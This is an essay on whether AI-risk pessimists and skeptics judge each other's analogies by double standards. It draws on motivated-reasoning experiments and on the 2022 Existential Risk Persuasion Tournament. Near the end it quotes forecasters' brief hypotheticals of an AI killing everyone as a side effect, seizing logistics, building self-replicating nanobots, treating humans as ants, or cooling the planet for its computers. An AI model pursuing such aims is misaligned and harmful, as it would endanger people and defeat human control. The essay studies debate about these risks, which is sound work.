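Some skeptics may trust observed frequencies more than theory. People have used spam filters and aircraft for decades and know roughly how often they fail. Nobody has a failure rate for meetings with aliens, and as far as we know, natural selection has produced a species that builds computers only once. A skeptic who wants a track record will reject most alarming analogies without having to consider where they lead. The rule is also almost certain to favor skeptics on the question of extinction, since no historical record can include a catastrophe that killed everyone. (How far the two camps differ in their trust in theory is a question for the adversarial collaboration described later.)

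A pessimist might instead draw no conclusions about AI risk from systems that are less capable than the people who control them, such as spam filters, Google Maps and dogs.

People who apply such a rule to every analogy don't have a double standard, even if they never challenge an analogy they like. We can test whether the rule is applied evenly by checking it against the analogies they like. The pessimist's rule also excludes the chimpanzee analogy, because a chimpanzee can maul its owner but is less capable than the people who keep it in a zoo. Barnett and his co-authors objected that dragons don't exist, but the same objection applies to the genetically enhanced humans in their own analogy.

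Scott Alexander's essay *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) takes an example from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Suppose someone had claimed an ox that Heraclitus had bought, on the grounds that it had changed since the sale and was no longer the ox he paid for. Perry thinks Heraclitus would quickly have come up with a looser notion of identity. Heraclitus would have been applying the strict notion consistently only if he had been willing to give up the ox.

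Even if a camp's favorite analogies pass its own test, the camp could have chosen that test because they pass it. To test for this, researchers could ask people to state their rule in advance, and could check whether skeptics who want frequencies for AI also want them for nuclear war.

### Doubting an argument because of its conclusion

Most people who see a clever proof that 1 equals 2 conclude that it contains a mistake before they find one. Readers might similarly infer, with less certainty, that an analogy is flawed because they doubt its conclusion. Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be.

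Suppose that half of all analogies are sound. Sound ones point to the truth 80% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. A reader who thinks a conclusion is 90% likely to be true now meets an analogy that supports it, and hasn't yet examined the details. A sound analogy could support the conclusion because the conclusion is true and the analogy is right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or because the conclusion is false and the analogy is wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The total is 0.74. An unsound analogy would support it with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives

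P(sound, given that it supports the conclusion) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60.

For a reader who thinks the conclusion is only 10% likely, the 0.74 becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the probability that the analogy is sound is about 0.34. The two readers disagree about the analogy even though they follow the same rule. For a reader who thinks the conclusion is 50% likely, the probability that the analogy is sound stays at 0.50, because the analogy's conclusion gives that reader no information about whether it is sound.

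Suppose that pessimists put the probability of catastrophe at 90%, skeptics put it at 10%, and both challenge analogies in proportion to their doubts. Each camp will challenge 65.8% of unwelcome analogies and 40.3% of welcome ones, a gap of 25.5 points. If they instead challenge every analogy they think is more likely unsound than sound, they will challenge all the unwelcome ones and none of the welcome ones, a gap of 100 points. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, so the gap depends heavily on how much doubt people need before they object.

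This is uneven treatment by the definition used here, because the readers judge equally good analogies differently depending on the conclusions they support. Its defenders call it rational. Kelly quotes the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, whose subjects gave better ratings to studies of the death penalty that agreed with their own views. The psychologists wrote that "there can be no real quarrel" with inferring that such studies are stronger evidence, at least when people have good grounds for their expectations. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies the same reasoning to news. A Bayesian reader who is unsure how good a source is will think better of it when its reports match the reader's expectations.

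We can't tell from a count of challenges whether people are reasoning this way or just believing what they want to believe. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that, in a natural model of how people form beliefs, anyone partly driven by a wish to reach a certain conclusion will end up with exactly the same beliefs as some pure Bayesian who started with different beliefs, whatever information they both receive. Little concludes that comparing how different groups respond to information has "no diagnostic value" for detecting motivated reasoning.

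Ditto (2019) doesn't accept this kind of defense. Replying to critics of a meta-analysis of political bias, Ditto says that its studies were chosen as the least vulnerable to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople regard them as demonstrations of bias. The first point is stronger, because agreement that something is bias doesn't show what caused it.

Some experiments are designed to separate the two explanations. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) has sources tell people that the median of their beliefs is too high or too low. People consider both equally likely, so a Bayesian would learn nothing about whether to trust the source. Thaler nevertheless found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on topics including immigration, climate change and gun laws. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari vary the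 order in which people receive information. Order shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final beliefs, but it may matter if one piece of information changes how a person wants to interpret the next.

The Bayesian excuse also doesn't cover a reader who dismisses the analogy entirely. The reader who began at 10% thinks the analogy is probably unsound, but should still raise the probability of its conclusion to about 17%, because even a doubtful analogy is slightly more likely to point to the truth than away from it. Bardolph and Coulson's students moved, on average, toward whichever side's arguments they had read, despite their uneven ratings, and they didn't become more polarized.

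The conclusion should also affect readers' judgment of an analogy less as they learn more about the argument itself. Suppose both readers find a fault that is 20 times as common in unsound analogies as in sound ones. Their probabilities that the analogy is sound fall from 0.60 and 0.34 to about 0.07 and 0.03, so they nearly agree. This explanation therefore excuses uneven scrutiny better in people who skim an unfamiliar analogy than in people who have argued about chimpanzees and evolution for years.

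Three tests would help separate the explanations. Researchers could reverse an analogy's conclusion while keeping the rest the same, as some experiments on other topics do. They could also make readers answer every analogy, and they could apply a camp's stated rule to its own analogies. These tests would not distinguish someone who merely wants one side to be right from someone who doubts implausible conclusions, because both could produce the same results.

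| Explanation | Reverse the conclusion | Make readers answer every analogy | Apply the camp's rule to its own analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse analogies | Verdict stays the same | Gap remains and matches the neutral baseline | Most pass |
| Limited time or unequal stakes | Objections move to the version readers think is wrong or dangerous | Gap shrinks or disappears | Many may fail, and members admit it |
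| One consistent rule | Verdict stays the same | Gap remains | Those that the camp accepts pass |
| Implausible conclusion | Verdict changes | Gap remains, but shrinks as readers study the analogies | Some may fail, because the conclusion drove the verdict |

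## What experiments on other divided groups show

In disputes about other subjects, people usually judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts their views. Experimenters have found this so often that it would be surprising if either AI camp were free of it. But the effect varies widely in size, and researchers have struggled to show that one side of a dispute is generally more biased than the other.

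Many of these experiments avoid the problem of the neutral baseline by giving people the same evidence with opposite conclusions. Any flaw in one version is also in the other, so readers who rate them differently must be reacting to the conclusion.

### Studies of the death penalty

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which Kelly discusses. The experimenters recruited 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two made-up studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The experimenters kept the research methods the same and changed only the results. Both groups found the results and procedures more convincing when they agreed with the conclusion.

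*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) later expressed the size of this effect as a correlation of 0.643, where 0 would mean that agreeing with the conclusion made no difference to the ratings. If the students had simply challenged or accepted each study, and had challenged half of them overall, that correlation would mean they challenged 82% of the unwelcome studies and 18% of the welcome ones, a scrutiny gap of 64 points. This is only a rough translation, because the students actually gave ratings on a scale.

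The effect was 0.740 for supporters of the death penalty and 0.518 for opponents. With 24 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Lord and colleagues also reported that the students moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence, but this claim has held up less well than the uneven ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in which people again gave much better ratings to essays they agreed with. On capital punishment, people also reported that their attitudes had become more polarized. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that people who start with a moderate view seldom become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people can move apart even if they evaluate the evidence without bias. So if pessimists and skeptics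 both became more confident after reading the same report on AI, this wouldn't show that either camp had a double standard, and a lack of polarization wouldn't show that they had read it fairly.

In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) studied what people do while reading arguments, which the students' ratings don't show. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. This is the closest of these results to the scrutiny gap, because it concerns how hard people look for flaws as well as what they conclude. It also suggests that uneven objections don't arise only because people keep quiet about flaws they notice on their own side.

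*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that people rated arguments about affirmative action and gun control as stronger when they agreed with them. Ditto and colleagues left this study out of their analysis because the arguments for the two sides differed substantially in content. The chimpanzee and Google Maps analogies also differ in content, so comparing how a pessimist treats each one has the same problem.

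### Parapsychologists and their critics

Results from undergraduates may not apply to people who assess arguments for a living. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and then practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both the students and the scientists judged research to be better when it agreed with their existing beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

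The scientists disagreed about extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists, who study abilities such as telepathy, and 131 skeptics. Roughly 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 skeptics (30%) replied. They read about a hypothetical telepathy experiment with either a good or a bad design. The designs differed, for example, in how the experimenters chose targets at random and how well they separated the "sender" from the "receiver". The result either supported telepathy or didn't. The scientists then answered nine questions on a seven-point scale.

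Both camps gave better ratings to experiments whose results they agreed with. The effect was larger among the skeptics, but the evidence for that difference is weak, because it was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) and most people didn't return the survey.

Even if skeptics of telepathy do show a larger effect than parapsychologists, their skepticism may have little to do with it. They may have been more certain of their views, and the graduate students showed a larger effect when they had stronger beliefs. The same could be true of AI. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% is more confident about the outcome than someone who puts it at 20%. If confidence drives the effect, AI skeptics could show a larger one than many pessimists without being less fair-minded in any other way.

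Skeptics did worse than parapsychologists on the ratings, but their written comments reflected the quality of the research better. Skeptics were less critical of the well-designed experiment than of the badly designed one, while parapsychologists were equally critical of both. In the AI debate, outsiders mostly have only the written objections to go on, so they may rank the camps differently than they would if they could see private ratings.

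### Newspapers, telephones and a defendant's character

Few experiments have tested how people judge analogies in particular, but lawyers constantly use analogies to argue that an earlier case should decide a new one. Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, propose that people's policy views affect their legal judgments by changing how similar a precedent seems to the case in front of them. They ran two experiments with mock newspaper reports of discrimination disputes, one on undergraduates and one on undergraduates and law students. Their model predicts the most bias when two cases are moderately similar. A precedent that matches the new case almost exactly, or hardly at all, leaves little room for opinion. Chimpanzees, evolution and earlier technologies all resemble AI in some ways and differ from it in others, so if the model is right, people's opinions are most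 likely to distort comparisons like these.

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied two competing analogies using an invented lawsuit. A software company called Quest sues an investor, Jack Smith, who posted a negative message about it on an online bulletin board. After the post, Quest's share price plummeted and the company went bankrupt. Quest argues that the Internet is like a newspaper, which libel law covers, while Smith argues that it is like a telephone system, which libel law doesn't cover. They also disagree about five other points, including whether the message was well-founded and whether Smith was being vindictive.

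In the first experiment, 54 undergraduates rated the arguments separately before they knew anything about the lawsuit. They then read the case, reached a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon set aside six students who changed their minds late in the process. Of the other 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three-quarters chose one of the two highest levels of confidence on a five-point scale.

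At the start, both groups rated both analogies mildly favorably, with averages between 0.82 and 1.12 on a scale from −5 to 5. The two ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.28), so students who liked one analogy tended to like the other slightly more. After the verdict, the correlation was −0.65. Students who decided for Quest now liked the newspaper analogy and disliked the telephone one, and students who decided for Smith did the opposite.

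The two groups had rated the analogies about equally at the start, so an earlier preference for one of them can't explain the split. The experimenters also told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked for their ratings and preliminary leanings in the meantime. Most of the shift had already happened by then, so the students weren't only justifying a verdict they had already given.

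None of these students belonged to a camp, so people can treat analogies unevenly without being loyal to a side. Someone reading about AI for the first time, with no stake in the answer, could start dismissing one side's comparisons just because they had made up their mind.

Holyoak and Simon ran another experiment with 80 students to see whether they could cause such a shift. They told half of the 64 students who read the Quest case that Smith had a history of honest concern about companies he invested in, and the other half that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. Smith's character has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper. Of those who read about the unscrupulous Smith, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the honest one. The information about Smith also changed how the students judged whether his message was well-founded and whether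 it had caused the bankruptcy. But its effect on their ratings of the analogies was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant fact can change people's judgments of other arguments, but it is only suggestive evidence that the same happens with analogies.

The same students also read about a pay dispute at an online information company. The contract tied bonuses to those at similar firms nearby, so the students had to decide whether the company was more like the local newspaper or the local telephone company. Those who had preferred the newspaper analogy in the libel case tended to prefer it again, with a correlation of 0.45 between the two cases. So if somebody in the AI debate accepts a weak analogy once and then uses it in ten other arguments, a researcher could count ten double standards where there was one mistake.

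People may also be unable to report reliably how their own views have changed. In a smaller experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before they read about the lawsuit. Students who later sided with Smith had started with an average score of −0.30 but remembered it as −1.32 (negative scores favor Smith). Only 18 students completed this test, so the numbers are uncertain, though Holyoak and Simon report a similar shift in memory across their experiments. Pessimists and skeptics who say they have always found the other side's favorite analogy unconvincing may be making the same mistake.

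*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, which used another legal case, found that when people changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed to match. Researchers could look for the same effect in people who have moved from one AI camp to the other. If these people now reject analogies they once defended, and can't name anything new they have learned about those analogies, changing camps probably contributed to the rejection.

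### Whether opposed camps are equally biased

Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 American visitors to a psychology website and found that Democrats considered the average Republican much more biased than the average Democrat, while Republicans believed the reverse. Pessimists and skeptics likewise accuse each other of being the more biased side. Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experimental studies, which had a total of 18,815 participants, to find out whether either party was right.

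They included only experiments on Americans that gave liberals and conservatives closely matched information that differed in which side it favored. Some experiments reversed the findings of a study, as Lord and colleagues had done. Others changed the source, for example by attributing the same welfare policy to Democrats or to Republicans.

The average effect was a correlation of 0.245. By the same rough conversion as before, this is a scrutiny gap of about 25 points, with people challenging 62% of unwelcome items and 38% of welcome ones. The capital punishment experiment found a much larger effect than most, at 0.643. Published studies averaged 0.266 and unpublished ones 0.139, so the published literature alone would probably exaggerate the effect.

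Liberals averaged 0.235 and conservatives 0.255. When Ditto and colleagues compared the two groups within each study, the average difference was 0.009, which was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that neither side was much more biased than the other on average across many topics, but AI risk is only one topic. Ditto and colleagues estimate that in 95% of similar studies, the true difference would be between 0.175 in one direction and 0.175 in the other. The results of individual experiments vary even more because they also reflect chance. A negative number in the table means that people gave better ratings to information that went against their side.

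| Issue and number of people | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control, 156 | 0.270 | −0.248 |
| Gun control, 397 | 0.072 | 0.352 |
| Medical marijuana, 134 | 0.518 | 0.596 |
| Several social policies, 211 | 0.536 | −0.201 |
| Average of all 51 studies | 0.235 | 0.255 |

Opposite sides appeared more biased in the two gun control experiments, so someone who had seen only one would have been confident of a conclusion that the other contradicted. A single experiment on AI analogies could mislead people in the same way, especially if it used only a few analogies.

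Baron and Jost (2019) argue in *False Equivalence* that the meta-analysis doesn't show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They object that the selection of studies favored a finding of symmetry, that the studies may have measured rational Bayesian updating instead of bias, and that social psychologists are too ready to treat the two sides as equivalent.

In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues say that the studies covered a wide range of issues central to American politics and compared the two sides fairly. Their case is stronger because very few of the original experimenters set out to compare liberals with conservatives. Most didn't report separate results for the two groups, so they probably didn't choose their materials to produce a tie.

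The Bayesian objection is harder to answer. Two camps could have the same scrutiny gap even if only one had good grounds for its doubts. So if a matched experiment found the same gap in AI pessimists and skeptics, that wouldn't prove they were equally at fault. Ditto and colleagues urge researchers to move beyond broad generalizations about political differences that ignore time and context.

### When the rivals ran the experiment together

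Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, tried to settle a related dispute by having rival researchers design the test together. Some of them had argued that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, some that the two sides are equally rigid, and some that people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that at least one of them considered flawed. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

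The two studies had 2,455 and 3,726 American participants. They rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting the statements and then rated them again. The researchers paired statements that favored opposite sides, such as the claims that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. They attributed the evidence to sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

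In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second study, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation in each study and about a twentieth in the combined data. The combined figure is probably smaller because the first study had a larger share of conservatives and its evidence moved everybody further, which raised the conservatives' combined average.

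People with more extreme politics also moved slightly less. In the combined data, being one standard deviation more extreme went with moving 1.0 to 1.5 points less, while being one standard deviation more conservative went with moving 0.6 to 1.0 points less. (These figures cover overall, social and economic ideology, as the participants described their own views.)

The rivals agreed on the numbers but could still interpret them differently. They wrote that people who think conservatives are more rigid and people who think both sides are about equally rigid would each see reasonably strong support for their view. They had deliberately not agreed in advance on how small a difference would be too small to matter. If pessimists and skeptics run a joint test, they could avoid this problem by agreeing on that threshold before they see the results.

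Differences between individual participants accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how far people moved, and the difference between liberals and conservatives was far too small to explain much of that quarter. If the same holds for AI, knowing who is making an argument would be more useful than knowing which camp they belong to.

Being slow to change one's mind doesn't by itself show a double standard, though, since someone who moves only two points in response to any evidence, welcome or unwelcome, treats both kinds alike. Most participants also weren't rigid. Depending on the statement, between 54% and 68% rated it as more accurate after reading the evidence, and between 11% and 25% rated it as less accurate. This counts against the idea that people in opposed camps refuse to listen, even if they do judge unwelcome arguments more harshly.

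### From voters and students to AI experts

These experiments tested voters and students, so using them to predict how AI experts behave is itself an argument by analogy. If the AI risk debate resembles the topics in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, a reasonable first guess is that each camp would have a gap of about 25 points in a matched test. This guess is very uncertain, because Ditto and colleagues expect the true effect to lie between almost nothing (0.003) and 0.486 in 95% of similar studies.

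Some differences suggest that the gap is larger among people who argue about AI than among participants in these experiments. Many people who argue about AI have strong opinions, and the effect was larger among Koehler's graduate students with strong beliefs. Miller and colleagues found that polarization was also generally stronger in people with extreme attitudes. People who argue about AI can also choose which analogies to discuss, whereas participants have to respond to whatever the experimenter gives them.

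Expertise could narrow the gap, if experts notice flaws in their own side's analogies that students would miss, or it could widen it. Koehler's practising scientists still favored research they agreed with, and Ditto and colleagues cite growing evidence that knowing more about a topic makes political bias worse. Drummond (2019) notes that once an issue has become controversial, people with more education are often further apart than people with less. That doesn't show that the more educated people judged arguments less fairly, since they may have known more arguments for their position.

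Experts can also disagree about an analogy because they know different things. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article about legal reasoning, argues that whether two cases look similar depends on a person's knowledge, experience and training. A biologist may see a resemblance between AI training and evolution, while a software engineer may see one to earlier software. If biologists were more pessimistic than engineers, this would look like bias even if everyone applied the same standard. The students in the libel case had no such differences in training to explain their opposite opinions of the telephone analogy.

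Even an accurate average for AI experts wouldn't show how many of them apply double standards. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis can't show this for liberals and conservatives either, because each participant judged only one version of the evidence, so the experiments can compare only group averages and not one person's judgments of both versions.

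## What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, offered 169 superforecasters and experts money to forecast threats to humanity and to persuade one another over several months. Unlike voters and students in an experiment, they had time to think and a reason to care whether they were right. Hardly any of them changed their minds. The forecasts give some grounds for suspecting the reasoning of the participants who feared AI most, but FRI didn't measure how participants treated each other's analogies.

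### Four stages

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. (Her table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures may be the wrong way round.)

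FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the tournament's stages in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. FRI then merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

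FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it asked people to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. It also gave prizes for good explanations.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts in the table are the 29 or 30 who specialized in AI.

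| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Scott Alexander writes in *The Extinction Tournament*, his review on Astral Codex Ten, that FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most still didn't want to change their forecasts.

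The two groups are only rough stand-ins for skeptics and pessimists. Peter McCluskey, whose account of the tournament Alexander quotes at length, was a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction at 3%, which many pessimists would consider too low. The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

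### Forecasts that nobody will check

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians working carefully through clues about the distant future. It would be less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them. Two findings fit this explanation. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long range but not about the short range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

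Anyone who predicted something wild for 2024 risked looking foolish that year, but a forecast for 2100 carries almost no such risk. Humanity's survival until then would favor the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03 (0.9962 divided by 0.97). So if pessimists make moderate forecasts when events can prove them wrong and extreme ones otherwise, they may have been moderate because they expected to be checked.

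However, an unbiased pessimist could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects AI to be fairly harmless until it can outwit people, and then very dangerous, should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the end of the century. Karger gave a similar account in the interview. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, their median short-range forecasts barely differed. He thought the short-range questions covered specific indicators, which are little help in predicting how AI will advance and how regulators will respond over 50 to 100 years.

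How extreme a forecast looks also depends on whether forecasts are compared by difference or by ratio. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 is 2.6 percentage points above the superforecasters', while the gap for 2030 is 0.02 points. But the ratio is largest for 2030, when the experts' median is 200 times as high, and falls to about eight by 2100. These are medians of whole groups, so they don't refute a finding about the strongest AI-risk proponents, but they show that being "extreme in the long range" can depend on which measure is used. Estimates of very small probabilities are also sensitive to how the question is asked. One commenter on the announcement noted that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold.

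The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain away, because FRI paid for accuracy on that question. Even so, the cause could be that pessimists spend much of their time with people who share their views. McCluskey wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress in AI was mostly hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. Someone in that position has had little practice defending alarming analogies and may wrongly think they need no defense.

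If Karger and colleagues are right, pessimists probably check alarming analogies less than they should. But this is a guess about how pessimists reached their forecasts. One person could put extinction at 20% after testing every analogy by the same rules, and another could reach the same number after testing only the reassuring ones.

Participants also gave more mundane explanations for the lack of persuasion. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the announcement, said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the subject. A third suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. FRI's 2023 follow-up with 22 participants was partly a response to these problems.

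### Whether skeptics faced the same test

Karger and colleagues emphasize two findings, both about strong proponents of AI risk. Testing skeptics the same way would mean checking whether the least worried participants made unusually low long-range forecasts, and whether they underestimated other participants' forecasts.

The first half of that test would be difficult to make fair, because which side can be more extreme depends on how distance from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is measured. Only pessimists can be far from the median in percentage points, since a forecast of zero chance of extinction is just 0.38 points below it, while a forecast of 20% is almost 20 points above. But skeptics can be much further away if distance is measured as a ratio. A forecast of 0.0001% is 3,800 times lower than the median, while a forecast of 100% is only about 263 times higher.

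Hadshar reports that among both AI experts and superforecasters, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The best fifth of the superforecasters gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. So skeptics probably misjudged other people less badly than pessimists did.

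That isn't strong evidence that they reasoned better. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have predicted each other better because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Skeptics may therefore have done better partly because they knew more of the participants.

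And the main finding applies to both sides. If refusing to move is a sign of looking for confirming evidence, superforecasters showed it too.

### The accuracy check

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. On three tests of AI models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and on the date when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

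A forecast can be wrong without any double standard, so the superforecasters' errors don't prove that they were too quick to dismiss comparisons that pointed to fast progress. Someone who treated all precedents alike in 2022 could have been misled because most of them happened to point to slow progress. It was also possible to be right by luck without ever examining a reassuring argument.

On the climate questions, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but experts were further off than superforecasters. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and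 more accurate on climate. This looks more like a general distrust of bold claims about technology than a special standard for AI, though a handful of questions can't establish that.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The questions also favored people who expect little to happen. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. A skeptic who dismissed every alarming comparison would have done well on those questions, even if their reasoning was poor.

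But accuracy could help set the neutral baseline. The Olympiad result weakens the argument that recent AI progress is just another round of hype, so a neutral judge should find more fault with that comparison now than in 2022. The result has no bearing on analogies about the goals a powerful AI would have.

### Raccoons, grey goo and Ray Kurzweil

Both groups put the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Alexander observes that they generally agreed where there was a clear historical record and disagreed about things that had never happened. For those, they had to choose what to compare the future with, and Hadshar quotes many of their choices. The last column of the table gives an opposing consideration, which often came from a different team and wasn't necessarily a reply.

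| Comparison | What forecasters inferred | Consideration on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as Ray Kurzweil's | AGI may be further off than enthusiasts think | Progress on specific tasks has often beaten experts' predictions |
| Raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate | It would leave remote tribes alone too | It could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding |
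| Uncontacted tribes, who don't need the rest of civilization | Somebody would survive | AI could develop technologies that nobody has thought of yet |
| 78 years of improvement in data processing | Even a fraction of that progress would make AI far more powerful within decades | Current methods may not lead to AGI without a breakthrough |
| Supply chains during COVID | An AI that controlled logistics could do great harm | The world's armies would try to stop it |
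| Grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of self-replicating nanobots | AI could cause a mass extinction | Nobody knows whether an AI could manufacture such things on a large enough scale |

McCluskey also reports that skeptics used an analogy to the internet against him. They argued that the internet had done less for economic growth than people predicted, which suggested that those who predict the biggest effects from a new technology tend to be wrong.

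Some of these would be useful for testing for double standards. Barnett's complaint about the chimpanzee, that the arguer picked a convenient animal, could also be made about the raccoon. People have left raccoons alone, but they wiped out the dodo, which was no threat to them either. Hadshar's quotations don't show whether the forecasters who liked the raccoon analogy asked about the dodo, or whether anyone on their team raised it.

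The argument from failed predictions is a more promising test for double standards, because one team stated an explicit rule. It wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had been far too optimistic about progress and that their forecasts should be taken with a grain of salt, "as should all expert forecasts". That rule is even-handed, since it also covers experts who say there is nothing to worry about. Members of another team argued against giving much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, partly because of his record of incorrect predictions. By the same rule, superforecasters' record on AI progress now counts against their reassuring forecasts. Asking the people who used the rule in 2022 whether they accept this would fairly test whether they apply it to both sides.

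Some forecasters did acknowledge weaknesses in their own comparisons and arguments. The one who brought up grey goo mentioned that Eric Drexler, who proposed the idea, had since walked back his concerns, but then asked what would prevent an AGI from building the nanobots anyway. That question leaves the other side to prove that it couldn't. Another forecaster, arguing that AIs probably wouldn't have ill intent, conceded that they might see us as ants, a nuisance that is easily dealt with.

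Alexander responded to the other side's comparisons as a pessimist who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. He was unimpressed by the objection that recent progress might all be hype, and wrote that hearing such arguments made it harder to take the experts seriously. But he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% because so many capable people disagreed with him. His response therefore looks like dismissal or partial persuasion, depending on whether one considers only his verdict on the arguments or only his estimate.

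### From a summary to a count

These quotations can't be used to measure how often either side applied a double standard. Karger warned that the summaries of the arguments were filtered through the research assistants who read the text and picked out the main patterns. The quotations come from explanations that each team wrote jointly, so they usually don't show who held which view. They are also sorted by whether they support higher or lower forecasts, not by who challenged what. The sorting went wrong at least once, when one team listed the idea that an AI might cool the planet to benefit its computers, making it uninhabitable for humans, as a reason for a *lower* forecast.

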